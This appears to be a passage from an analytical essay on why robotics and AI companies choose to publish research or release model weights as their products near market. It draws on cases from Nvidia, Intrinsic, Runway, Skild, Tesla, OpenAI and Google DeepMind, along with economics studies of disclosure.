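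Early secrets also tend not to last. If rivals learn how an unpublished product or process works within about a year, as Mansfield found, they would know about a method discovered three years before the first sale by the time of launch, even if the company didn't publish it. A method discovered six months before the first sale might stay secret through the launch, when secrecy is worth the most.

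Hausman has given a reason to think the cost could fall instead. In late 2025 he told Sequoia Capital that robotics was in a "bootstrap phase", in which companies should use any data that helps them get a model good enough to deploy, including simulations, videos of people and recordings of remotely controlled robots. After that, he expects deployed robots to provide far more data than a company could collect beforehand, and eventually more than the internet holds. Because the robots would be doing paid work, the company would make money while collecting this data.

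If he is right, a paper reveals less and less of what matters. A rival could read how the company trains its models and still lack the recordings from thousands of robots in customers' buildings. By contrast, Physical Intelligence trained its first model on data from three buildings, Finn told No Priors. Other companies could collect similar data without much trouble.

The company's work on its π*0.6 model shows what this later data looks like. Its robots had previously learned mostly by imitating people, and Hausman said that collecting more of that data stopped improving their performance. For π*0.6, the robots attempted three tasks themselves while people marked each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes stepped in to correct them. Their throughput more than doubled.

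One of the tasks was folding cardboard boxes for chocolates. A new shipment of cardboard had poor perforations, so the flat sheets stuck together and the robot ended up with two boxes on the table. Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at the company, said that they would not have encountered this problem in a simulation. A rival that read the paper would know how to learn from such failures, but it would still have to encounter them itself.

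This argument has weaknesses. Springenberg also said that learning to make coffee better did not make the robot better at folding boxes, although he expected some transfer between similar tasks as the work grew. If experience in one job helps little in another, a company with robots in chocolate factories has no great advantage over a rival that starts with hotel laundries. And Hausman has an interest in this view, because it makes a company that deploys early look hard to catch.

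A published method could also help a rival more than the company that published it. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, the main remaining differences between developers will be computing power and data. If a lab with 200 working robots publishes a good way to learn from deployment, a manufacturer that adopts it across 20,000 robots would gain far more from it than the lab. So deployment data protects a publishing company only if the company has more of it than its competitors.

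Customers' experience with a model also affects whether they stay with it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that chooses how open to make its model, a business that adapts the model for its users, and a competitor that arrives later. The business learns to adapt the first model more cheaply as people use it, which gives it a reason to stay. But greater openness can also make the competitor's model easier to use, and if the business can apply its experience to that model, the first developer will find it harder to keep the business as a customer. Robot engineers can apply much of their skill to another company's model, so this kind of loyalty may be weak in robotics.

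Near market, a lab whose publication adds 2 points to the chance of success can lose only about 1 point of share before publishing leaves it worse off. Publishing would therefore not be worthwhile even if the loss stayed at 5 points instead of rising to 7. Hausman's argument helps the case for openness only if deployment data cuts the loss to almost nothing.

That may be possible for papers. Suppose a paper raises a lab's chance of success from 80% to 81%, mostly through recruiting. Publishing it is worthwhile if it reduces the lab's share by less than about half a point, and a paper on a method that needs a fleet of robots might meet that test. Releasing weights probably wouldn't, because they contain part of what the company learned from its deployment data. The company would also lose data from customers who ran their own copies, and with it some of the advantage that Hausman describes.

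### What the model leaves out

The model holds the value of the market fixed, although publishing could enlarge it. Open models may lead to cheaper robots and more trained engineers, and customers may buy sooner. In the near-market example, publishing would break even if it made the market about 18% larger. That would be a large effect for one company's releases, but it is conceivable in a new industry.

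The model also leaves out timing, because its lab decides only once, whereas real companies decide again with every project. A company that keeps a result quiet this year can publish it next year, but it can't undo a release of weights. When a lab is unsure how close the market is, this is a reason to wait, or to release something older in the meantime. Hausman said his company had expected to need about five years to get a robot to do something valuable in a commercial setting, but did it much sooner. A lab that misjudges its time to market by that much could give away a model it was about to need.

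Some of what a lab gains by publishing also doesn't fit into *p* or *s*. Hausman told Sequoia Capital that the company released models partly because it couldn't find out by itself what they could do. Outsiders had since tried them on driving, surgical robots and farming. This information helps a company choose where to sell, which matters more when its products are close to sale.

The model also treats a lab as a single decision-maker that either publishes or doesn't. *Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge*, by Gans, Murray and Stern, instead describes disclosure as a bargain between a company and its researchers, who can settle on secrecy, a patent, a paper, or both a patent and a paper. Patents and papers can complement each other, so stronger patent protection might make some companies more open. For a robot hand, combining the two could be a practical way to publish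 close to launch. Patents do little to protect a training method, so the researchers and their employer would have less room to compromise.

Finally, the inequality counts only what the lab earns. Bostrom is mostly concerned with everyone else, and he thinks more openness is probably good for society in the short term, even where it costs the developer money. His main worry concerns much more advanced AI. If several developers are nearly level, the leader may be unable to pause to make its system safe without losing its lead. A robot company that cared about either effect might reasonably publish when the inequality favors secrecy, or keep quiet when it favors publishing.

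## How a company's source of money changes what it can give away

The inequality above assumes that a lab earns its money from the robot model. Many robotics companies earn it elsewhere, from chips, factory software, video tools or the robots themselves. A rival with a copy of the model may do them little harm, or may even bring in sales. So two companies equally close to the market can make opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

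### Giving away one product to sell another

A robot model and the computer that runs it are complements, as are models and robots. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers pay $2,000 per robot for a model, and at that price they buy 10,000 robots. Each robot also needs an on-board computer, which earns its maker $800. If the model were free, customers would buy 40,000 robots.

| Income of a company that sells | Model costs $2,000 | Model is free |
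|---|---|---|
| Only the model | $20 million | $0 |
| The model and the computers | $28 million | $32 million |

Giving the model away ruins one company and earns the computer maker an extra $4 million. That gain depends on how strongly customers respond to the price. If a free model brought the total to only 30,000 robots, the computer maker would earn $24 million and do better to charge. The gain also depends on who sells the computers. If a competitor's chips ran the free model equally well and won half the orders, the computer maker would earn $16 million.

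Once someone offers a good model for free, others can no longer charge $2,000 for theirs. A computer maker then loses very little by releasing its own model, but a company that sells only models has to find something else to charge for.

Companies rarely give away everything, even when they sell a complement to what they release. In *Cui Bono?*, Alexy, George and Salter (2013) call this partial disclosure "selective revealing". They expect more of it from a company whose work comes in separable parts, because it can reveal one part without exposing the rest. They also expect it when a different technology threatens to replace the company's own, since the company would rather have imitators than see everyone move to the alternative.

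Alexy and colleagues argue that a company can gain even from users who give nothing back. People who build on its work adopt its formats and vocabulary, which makes it easier for the company to use whatever they later publish or accidentally reveal. This is plausible for robot models, because teams have to agree on how to record a movement before they can share anything. The article is mostly theory, though, illustrated with cases. In one, IBM opened 500 patents to open-source developers in 2005, and Nokia and NEC then opened patents of their own.

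The evidence is more systematic for embedded Linux, a version of the free operating system that runs inside devices. The companies that use it mostly sell the devices or their components. Joachim Henkel studied them in *Selective revealing in open innovation processes*, with a sample of 268. He found that companies gave many of their own improvements back to the public code without being obliged to, and that other companies gave them informal help in return. In a later study, *The emergence of openness* (2014), Henkel, Schöberl and Alexy traced how component makers came to do this. Customers asked for it first, then some component makers learned that it helped their business, and eventually they competed partly on how open they were.

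In a theoretical paper, Henkel considers firms that need the same two technologies but value them differently. Sharing can then be profitable even if no rule requires it. A maker of robot arms might care most about precise control and a warehouse company most about vision, so each could share the technology that matters less to its own sales. Two robot-model start-ups have more trouble reaching such a bargain, because the same technology matters most to both.

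### Nvidia's free robot models

Nvidia earns its money mainly from chips, so it has good reason to support other companies' robots, since each robot that runs an Nvidia model could also contain Nvidia chips. In March 2025 it released GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots. *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1* reports on humanoids from two other companies, Fourier and 1X, doing household tasks.

Nvidia says it releases models openly so that customers can adapt them. A general model hasn't been trained on a customer's particular robot, sensors or building, so the customer needs the weights, a licence that permits changes and tools for further training. Nvidia also joined more than 200 companies and organizations in signing a July letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Nvidia doesn't list chip sales among its reasons, but it points out that the smallest of its Cosmos 3 models, which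 robots can use to predict what will happen around them, runs on its own RTX, DGX and Jetson computers. It also announced new free models and a new Jetson module, the T4000, in the same press release on 5 January 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

Free models could also reduce chip sales. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches physical AI models for next-generation robots*, Nvidia says open models let developers skip the expensive first stage of training, which is when they need the most chips. Nvidia is probably betting that thousands of small customers, who each fine-tune a model and then buy a computer for every robot, will be worth more than a few dozen that train from scratch. To reach small customers, it has added GR00T 1.7 to LeRobot, Hugging Face's free robotics library.

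On 9 November 2026, Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin. This world action model predicts both how the robot should move and how the scene in front of it will change, so it can learn from ordinary videos of people, which contain no record of robot movements. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), on Nvidia's blog, reports that the model completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstration, and that its average success rate was 71% after one demonstration of each task and 95% after five.

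Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 as an open model before anyone could download it. In mid-November, the Huxiu reporter 易 (2026) wrote in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that Nvidia planned to release the weights and code in December.

Nvidia also released only part of its data. It trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person video filmed by people, and had released 100,000 of those hours by mid-November. In a controlled comparison that 易 describes, adding more such video raised the model's progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%. The three-quarters that Nvidia had not yet released therefore probably accounts for a good part of the model's quality. Developers can adapt GR00T 2 without that video, but they can't train an equally good model from the public part alone.

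In the title of an article, 易 asks whether Nvidia's summer will be a winter for companies that sell robot models. These companies compete with Nvidia's free models and with general-purpose AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated robot tasks, but needed 18.56 seconds for each decision. A fast version of Nvidia's GR00T 2 predicts a movement in about 0.124 seconds. 易 says start-ups still have an advantage in precise handling, touch and quick reactions.

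This is the threat of replacement that Alexy and colleagues describe, and it should push robot-model companies towards openness. It can't explain Nvidia's choice, because Nvidia began releasing models well before general-purpose models could control robots this well. Nvidia also sells chips to the companies that build general-purpose models, so it earns money whichever kind of model succeeds.

### Intrinsic opens the plumbing

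Intrinsic, which Alphabet founded in 2021 and moved into Google in February 2026, makes software for industrial robots. On 22 September 2026 it introduced Intrinsic Core, an open-source package that works with the Robot Operating System, the free software that many robotics developers already use. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Google's robotics unit Intrinsic open-sources its foundational infrastructure for intelligent robots* that Intrinsic wanted to spare developers from rebuilding the same basic software for every new robot. Intrinsic Core has an Apache 2.0 licence, as does openpi.

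Intrinsic opened only parts of its platform, Smith (2026) notes in *An open source approach to physical AI from Intrinsic*. The package includes software that adjusts a robot's path while it moves, plans grasps, avoids collisions and calibrates cameras, along with drivers for common arms and grippers. Intrinsic also released a complete example design for a robot that loads and unloads factory machines. Its website lists Flowstate, its tool for building robot applications, and the Intrinsic Vision Model separately from the open-source parts.

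The division between what Intrinsic gives away and what it keeps is easiest to see in vision. A robot has to work out the exact position and angle of a part before it can pick the part up. The program that Intrinsic gave away for this builds on Nvidia's FoundationPose. Intrinsic kept its own, much more distinctive vision model. It reported in October 2025 that this model had taken first place in seven of the eleven challenges in a benchmark competition called BOP, and that it didn't need separate training for each application. Intrinsic therefore opened a capability that others could already get and kept the one that set it apart, as Alexy and colleagues would expect of a company whose technology can be separated into parts.

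Intrinsic also published a problem for outsiders to work on. In its AI for Industry Challenge, 5,000 developers worked on handling cables for electronics manufacturing, and the company announced the winners on the same day as Intrinsic Core. Intrinsic has an obvious use for the results because it has a joint venture with the electronics manufacturer Foxconn. Alexy and colleagues point out that companies such as Intel and HP also announce research problems for universities to work on, then fund or hire the people with the best proposals. By running a contest, a company shows which problem it finds hard without revealing anything about its own solution.

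### Runway moves into robotics with open weights

Runway sells tools for making videos with AI. In September 2026 it introduced Praxis-1, its first world action model, built on the same kind of video training as its other models. At first a few launch partners ran it on their own machines: Noble Machines on a legged humanoid, Standard Bots on an industrial arm and Ultra on a two-armed warehouse robot. On 11 November Runway released the weights publicly under Apache 2.0, along with code for running and fine-tuning the model.

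Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) explains the decision under the heading "Why Open Weight". Its reasons come to this:

- American leadership in AI for physical machines will depend on investment in hardware and software, and on American models that are more open and work better together than current ones.
- Open weights let hardware developers run, inspect and adapt the model on their own terms.
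- The release continues Runway's work as a founding member of the Cosmos Coalition, Nvidia's group for open world models.

Runway moved Praxis-1 from a closed trial with partners to a public release, so the robot model became more open as it got closer to use. But Runway says it had already committed to an open model when it announced Praxis-1, which would make the two months before the release a staged launch rather than a change of mind.

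The reason about hardware developers is the most convincing, because it matches what embedded Linux customers told component makers. A company that builds warehouse robots won't want to depend on a model that its supplier could withdraw or make more expensive, and it can keep using downloaded weights whatever Runway decides later. The reason about American leadership fits the licence less well, since a Chinese robot maker can download Praxis-1 as easily as an American one. It makes more sense if leadership means that developers everywhere build on American models.

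Runway's own position, which it doesn't mention, probably matters at least as much as the reasons it gives. It came late to robotics, a field with well-funded specialists, and it sells other products, so it has few robotics sales to lose. It can still earn money from customers who want help, and in the announcement it asks anyone planning a deployment to contact its robotics team.

Praxis-1 also had only a small lead. On Nvidia's RoboLab-120 leaderboard it succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts, compared with 42.9% for the next model that Runway lists, FLUX 3 Action. If each model had 1,200 independent attempts, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten between equally good models. Habibi's theory predicts that a company with a small lead will be open, and this one might have disappeared before the company could sell it.

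Runway's list of released materials includes no training videos and no code for the first stage of training. Its researchers found that videos from the web were as useful for that stage as recordings of people steering robots. If so, a company with a large video collection and long experience training on it keeps an advantage even after releasing its model's weights.

### Research as evidence for investors

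A company without revenue needs another way to convince investors, and research results are an obvious candidate. *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure* (Baruffaldi, Simeth and Wehrheim, 2024) tested whether companies publish for this reason. Brokerage houses employ analysts who study companies for investors. When two brokers merge or one closes, some companies lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to their research, and investors know less about them. The study compared 760 listed American companies affected by 43 such events between 2000 and 2010 with companies that had not lost an analyst.

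The companies that lost an analyst published 10.5% to 12.6% more scientific papers as a result. Their research spending and patenting didn't change, so they were probably disclosing more of their research rather than doing more of it. The increase was as high as 23.5% among companies that were short of money, with no clear increase among the others.

Companies that had little to lose from leaks published up to 23.0% more, while those with a lot to lose barely changed how much they published. A pre-commercial robotics lab is always raising money and has no sales for a rival to take, both of which favor publishing. As it gets closer to a product, leaks do more harm, so this reason for publishing should fade at about the same time as Finn's argument about competitors.

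It is less certain whether investors reward the papers. Simeth and Cincera (2015), in *Corporate Science, Innovation, and Firm Value*, studied 1,739 listed American high-technology companies from 1996 to 2006. They measured how highly investors valued each company by its Tobin's Q, which is its market value divided by the book value of its assets. One more publication per million dollars of research spending was associated with a Tobin's Q about 10% higher. The association was strongest for papers in leading journals. All else equal, a company with all its papers in those journals had a Tobin's Q about 12% higher than a company with none there.

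The link between publishing and company value varied widely by industry. It was strong for makers of scientific and medical instruments, whose customers read journals. In information and communication technology, the industry most like robot software, it was slightly negative and too weak to distinguish from zero. Patents that drew on science did go with higher company value there, so investors seem to have valued the use of science but not its publication. Simeth and Cincera think that leaks to rivals outweighed the benefits of publishing, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

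The study also left out companies with less than $500,000 in sales, on the grounds that investors judge them differently. Those are the companies most like a robotics start-up before its first product. Start-ups also raise money privately. Unlike someone who buys shares on a stock exchange, a venture investor can visit the lab, watch the robots fail and ask an expert to read unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement. Public research would matter less to that investor, though it may be what first attracts their interest.

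### Is a video enough?

A demonstration video seems an efficient way to impress investors. It reveals almost nothing about the method, takes a few days to make, and attracts far more viewers than a technical paper.

A weak company can make a good video almost as easily as a strong one. If a robot succeeds at a task 20% of the time, it has about a 96% chance of at least one clean success in 14 attempts, which take 42 minutes at three minutes each. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly need no more than two attempts. The finished videos may look identical, so an investor may not be able to tell from them which robot is more reliable.

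Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves*, reported from a Fortune conference in December 2025 that industry insiders consider acrobatic videos a misleading measure of progress. At the conference, Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robot-software company Skild AI, agreed that it is much easier to program a backflip than to get a robot to climb stairs. A backflip mostly requires the robot to control its own body, while stairs and door handles make it react to the world around it. Pathak has an interest in saying so because he sells software for the harder tasks, but that doesn't affect the point about physics.

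A peer-reviewed paper is more convincing because outsiders have checked it, and Baruffaldi and colleagues see this as one reason that investors take notice. Open weights are even better evidence, since an investor's adviser can download the model and count its failures. They also give away the most, because competitors can download the model too. A company near the market can get much of the benefit while keeping the weights private, by submitting the model to an outside benchmark or letting a few customers test it on a hosted service. I suspect that videos help companies get a first meeting with investors, but that they need evidence outsiders can check to get later funding.

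Revenue is better evidence for investors than open models are. Skild AI went from no revenue to tens of millions of dollars in 2025 (Heath, 2026, *Building one AI brain for every robot*), then raised $1.4 billion at a valuation of more than $14 billion. Physical Intelligence, with open models and no revenue, reached a valuation of $11.5 billion in the same year. Two companies can't settle the matter, but investors were evidently willing to fund both.

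### Companies that sell robots or their work

Skild sells one model that is supposed to control any robot. In 2025 it published research showing the same model operating a humanoid and a dog-like robot, and adapting when someone removed a limb. Results like these advertise the product to anyone with an unusual robot. But Pathak, like Hausman, is counting on data from robots in the field, and he told the Fortune conference that the first company to deploy will win. A company with that strategy has little reason to release its current weights, because it would lose both sales and data.

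Nvidia has invested in Skild, which builds on Nvidia's open Cosmos models without having to open its own. Figure AI, a humanoid robot maker that Nvidia lists among the companies adopting its technology, benefits in the same way. When a chip maker pays for shared models, robotics companies can free-ride on them instead of releasing models that competitors could use for free.

Companies that sell robots have more to gain from free models than chip makers do. In the earlier example, suppose a robot maker earns $5,000 on each robot and also owns the model. It would earn $7,000 per robot by charging for the model and $5,000 by giving it away, so the free model would be more profitable if it raised the company's sales by more than 40%. A chip maker that earned $800 per robot needed sales to rise by 250%. But the robot maker has to win those extra sales itself. If customers bought 40,000 robots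 but the company still sold only 10,000, its income would fall from $70 million to $50 million. It can reduce this risk by releasing a model that works best on its own robot.

Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, can get this benefit without releasing anything. In late 2026 it is due to start selling the humanoid that Nvidia designed as a common platform for academic researchers, and Nvidia is preparing free software for Unitree's own G1 robot. Every lab that learns the software may later buy Unitree's robots and Nvidia's chips. The arrangement also fits poorly with the idea that open models serve American leadership, since a Chinese manufacturer will earn money from each robot.

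Nvidia wants to do the same in factories. On 21 October it announced a reference humanoid, datasets and simulation tools. In *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, Rojas (2026) expects these to draw more industrial robot makers into using the same Nvidia software. Manufacturers that adopt it will find it easier to share work with each other but harder to switch to another chip supplier.

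For a company that sells robot labor by the hour, the model and the robot are costs rather than complements to its product, because customers buy neither one. Such a company might publish a hardware design to make robots cheaper, but releasing its model would let rivals offer the same labor.

Tesla combines several of these businesses. It builds the Optimus humanoid, the chips and software for it, and factories where the robot could work. It doesn't need outside developers to make the robot useful in its own plants, and its lawsuit over the Optimus hand shows how closely it guards the designs. Pathak, who competes with Tesla, has argued that its huge collection of driving data won't help Optimus learn to do new things. If that is right, Tesla has less of a head start in data than it seems to, and more reason to keep its hardware secret.

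The companies differ most in which part of their work they open:

| Company | What it sells | What it releases | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and computers | GR00T and Cosmos models, simulation software and 100,000 hours of human video, with GR00T 2's weights and code due in December 2026 | Chip designs and, as of mid-November, about three-quarters of the human video behind GR00T 2 |
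| Intrinsic (Google) | Software for industrial robots | Control, planning and calibration software, drivers and an example design | Flowstate and its own vision model |
| Runway | AI video tools | Praxis-1's weights and the code to run and fine-tune it | Training videos and the code for the first stage of training |
| Skild AI | A model that controls customers' robots | Research results | Data from robots at work and, presumably, its current model |
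| Tesla | Mainly cars | Demonstrations of Optimus | Optimus designs and software |

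## What other companies did as their products reached the market

Few robotics companies have sold general-purpose models for long enough to show whether they publish less once they have customers, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have sold language models for years. Most vision-language-action models are built on a language model, so the companies developing them have similar things to keep secret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now reveal less about their best models than they did before they had products. They still publish a lot, and other companies have released data, results and even weights while selling their products. As their products near the market, companies mostly seem to withhold what would help a rival copy them and keep publishing what helps sell them.

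### OpenAI planned to become less open

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders promised to encourage researchers to publish their work as papers, blog posts or code, and to share any patents with the world. Three days before they announced the laboratory, Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, told Sam Altman in an email that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

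On 2 January 2016, less than a month later, Sutskever emailed Musk about when the openness should end. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails has published the text. Sutskever was responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which AI improves so quickly that people have no time to correct mistakes. He argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it could keep the science to itself as long as everyone benefited from the results. Until then, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes".

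The inequality predicts the same path, from openness to secrecy. But Sutskever's reason for the secrecy was danger, and he doesn't mention commercial rivals in the email.

Musk replied "Yup" to the plan to become less open. OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after he sued the company, to show that he had agreed. In the body of its post, OpenAI ended the quotation just before the words about recruitment, which VentureBeat quoted in full. Defending secrecy as a way to protect the public is easier than explaining that openness had partly been a way to hire people.

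OpenAI's finances changed before its publishing did. Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had first planned to raise $100 million. In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, and late that year they decided to create a for-profit company. Investors, unlike donors, can lose money when rivals copy a lab's work.

In 2018 OpenAI removed a sentence from the mission statement in its tax filing saying it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found the change by comparing the filings from 2016 to 2024. The same year, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards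 to become more important. OpenAI announced this change well before it had a product to sell. The timing is consistent with a sincere worry about safety, but also with preparing to ask investors for billions.

### Weights first, then the recipe

OpenAI first held back a model's weights in February 2019. It had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and feared that people would use it to produce convincing false text in bulk. It released smaller versions first and the full model in November. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but said it led OpenAI to release its systems gradually and learn from how people use them.

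OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, came out in 2020, shortly before the company began selling access to its models through a hosted service. OpenAI did not release the weights, but its paper gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and listed the text collections used to train it. A competitor with enough money could follow much of the method.

OpenAI stopped publishing how it builds its models when it released GPT-4, nearly three years after it began selling access to its models. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. The report leaves out the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

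The GPT-4 Technical Report gives plenty of evidence that the model works. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, and a table compares it with its predecessor on dozens of other tests. OpenAI also released the software it used to test its models.

A section on scaling shows how carefully the company chose what to reveal. OpenAI's engineers wanted to know how well GPT-4 would predict text before they had finished training it. They trained smaller models in the same way, with at least 1,000 times less computing power, and fitted the curve

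L = a × C^b + c

where *C* is the computing power and *L* is the model's error. The curve predicted GPT-4's final error accurately. This is useful for a rival to know, because it means that a company can test a recipe cheaply before it commits to a huge training run. But the published graph measures computing power as a fraction of what GPT-4 used, so a rival can't work out from it how much to buy.

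OpenAI therefore stopped sharing its work in the order that the earlier analysis of papers and weights suggests. It stopped releasing its best weights around the time it started selling, and it stopped describing how it built its models only when the market had become crowded. A robotics company on a similar course would face pressure to withhold its weights when it got its first paying customers, well before it faced pressure to stop publishing papers.

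### Competition or safety?

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) the same week that the main reason for the secrecy around GPT-4 was that "it is simply a competitive environment". He told The Verge, in an interview excerpted on downes.ca, that GPT-4 had taken almost everyone at OpenAI a very long time to make and that many companies wanted to do the same. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason", but he expected that to change as the models became more powerful. Two days after its first article, Fortune (2023) reported that he had also said that releasing such models openly was a bad idea, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

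This is unusually good evidence about a company's motives, because safety sounds better than competition, so an executive who ranks competition higher is probably telling the truth. It also means the change Sutskever predicted in 2016 happened for a different reason from the one he gave then.

Outsiders rarely get such an admission, so they have to judge a company's motives by what it does. What it withholds is only limited evidence. Knowing GPT-4's size, computing power and mix of data would save a rival a lot of time in building its own model, but wouldn't help someone who wants to write scam emails with GPT-4, so withholding those details suggests a competitive motive. But in his 2016 email, Sutskever worried about people with enough hardware to build a dangerous system themselves, and those details would help them too. In 2023 the organizations with that much hardware were mostly OpenAI's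 competitors, so either motive would lead it to hide the same things from the same people.

Who a company lets see its unpublished methods is a better clue to its motives. A company that fears only misuse can show them to trusted auditors, while one that fears rivals has to worry that any outsider will pass them on. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 report that it planned to give technical details to more third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps such a promise, but one that does can more credibly say it is secretive for safety reasons.

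Timing can also help show whether a company is withholding a model for safety or for competitive reasons. The danger of a model grows with its abilities, while the harm from copying grows with sales, and the two usually rise together. GPT-2 was an exception, because OpenAI had no sales at stake when it withheld weights, which it released nine months later. Competition can't easily explain that decision, even if OpenAI's fears turned out to be wrong. OpenAI may also have benefited from the publicity, however.

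Companies may also keep their training data secret for legal reasons. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that releasing training data can expose a company to liability, and reports that nearly 30 lawsuits had accused AI developers of copyright infringement by spring 2025. A robotics lab that records its own robots faces less of this risk, but one that trains on internet videos could face similar claims.

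In August 2025 OpenAI released weights again, for two language models called gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Two days later it launched the stronger GPT-5 as a paid product. Earlier that year, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Altman had said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on releasing weights. The release fits Habibi's theory that companies open models that are only slightly better than what anyone can already download. It also fits selective disclosure, since OpenAI kept its best model, the training data and the training code private.

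Before this release, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. Companies that cite safety as a reason for withholding weights could do more of this kind of testing. If they name the harm they fear and measure how close a model comes to causing it, outsiders can see whether the reason still applies when the model is a year old.

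Robotics companies will find it harder to cite safety as a reason to withhold model weights. A model that folds laundry doesn't help anyone make a pathogen, although somebody could install it on an armed robot, or adapt it badly and injure a worker. If a robotics company stops releasing weights, competition is the likelier reason unless the company can describe a specific danger and explain how a hosted service would reduce it.

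### Google DeepMind slows its papers down

Google has more reason than most companies to regret publishing. Its researchers described the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI then built its GPT models on that design. This was a very large spillover, and it helped a rival that came to compete with Google's own products.

In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They had spoken to seven current and former research scientists. The company was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers today.

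A six-month delay in publication keeps a good part of a company's lead if a rival would need more than a year to discover the method without help, as the surveys of leaks suggest. The researchers still publish their paper, only later. But the delay works badly in a fast-moving field, because another lab may publish the same idea first and take the credit.

The staff's reactions support the idea that secrecy makes it harder to keep researchers. The Financial Times reported that the new rules had contributed to some departures, and one former researcher said that being unable to publish ends a research career. A person close to the company said that the rules helped researchers by sparing them work that the company would never have approved for publication, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts can be true, because a lab that publishes that many papers can satisfy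 most of its researchers while frustrating the few whose results matter most to its products.

Former researchers said that the company was also reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini models look bad next to competitors' models. The inequality leaves out this motive. An unflattering result gives rivals no technology, but it can reduce sales once the company has a product.

### What the paper counts show

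If companies publish less as their products near the market, they should publish fewer papers as AI becomes a business. Strauss and colleagues counted generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers who wrote the papers at five leading AI conferences. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers who funded the papers at ten conferences.

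| Study | Papers | What counts as company research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | The share of a paper's authors who work at one of the five companies | Signs of a broad fall from 2023 to 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind |
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 at five conferences, 2014 to 2024 | At least one author from industry | The industry share peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen |
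| Gnewuch and Ruas | About 49,800 at ten conferences, up to 2022 | A company named as a funder in the acknowledgements | 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022 |

All three found a fall, but they cover different periods and use different definitions, so they don't simply confirm each other. The fall in industry funding came between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT created a mass market for language models. Gnewuch and Ruas also count university papers that a company paid for, and miss a company's own paper if its acknowledgements don't mention the company. They treat their figures as a lower bound. They suggest that companies moved to preprints and their own websites, where publishing is quicker and cheaper, and that cost cutting may have played a part.

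If companies moved from conference papers to preprints and their own reports, a count of conference papers would make them look more secretive than they are. Meta published its LLaMA report as a preprint and OpenAI published the GPT-4 report itself, so neither adds to that count. A robotics company that explains its new model in a blog post with a long technical report attached would add nothing to it either.

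Strauss and colleagues avoid part of this problem by adding research from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival developer of language models. For Google they relied on OpenAlex, a public database of research that leaves out papers published only on company sites. If Google moved some of its work from preprints to its own site, its count would fall, while the same move by OpenAI would not lower OpenAI's count. The study also combines Google and DeepMind, so it can't show whether the papers disappeared from DeepMind, which introduced the stricter rules, or from the rest of Google.

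Microsoft's output also fell, as did that of Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The universities had no product to protect, so something else must explain part of the fall, perhaps a delay before the database lists recent papers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the universities' count fell from 100 papers to 80 and Google's from 100 to 50. If the same problem affected both equally, it would have reduced Google's count to 80, leaving a fall from 80 to 50, or about 38%, to explain. That would still be large, but competition wouldn't have to account for all of it. Strauss and colleagues mention both the publication limits and DeepMind's change from a pure research lab into the home of the Gemini products.

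The second explanation is that researchers who work on a product have less time to write papers, which involves no secrecy. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* reports a similar pattern between 1980 and 2006, when publications by company scientists fell in a range of industries. The paper describes changes in publishing habits as unlikely to be the main cause. Large companies seemed to have become less willing to invest in science. AI companies are hardly cutting back on research as a whole, but they may be moving people from research that produces papers to research that improves the next model.

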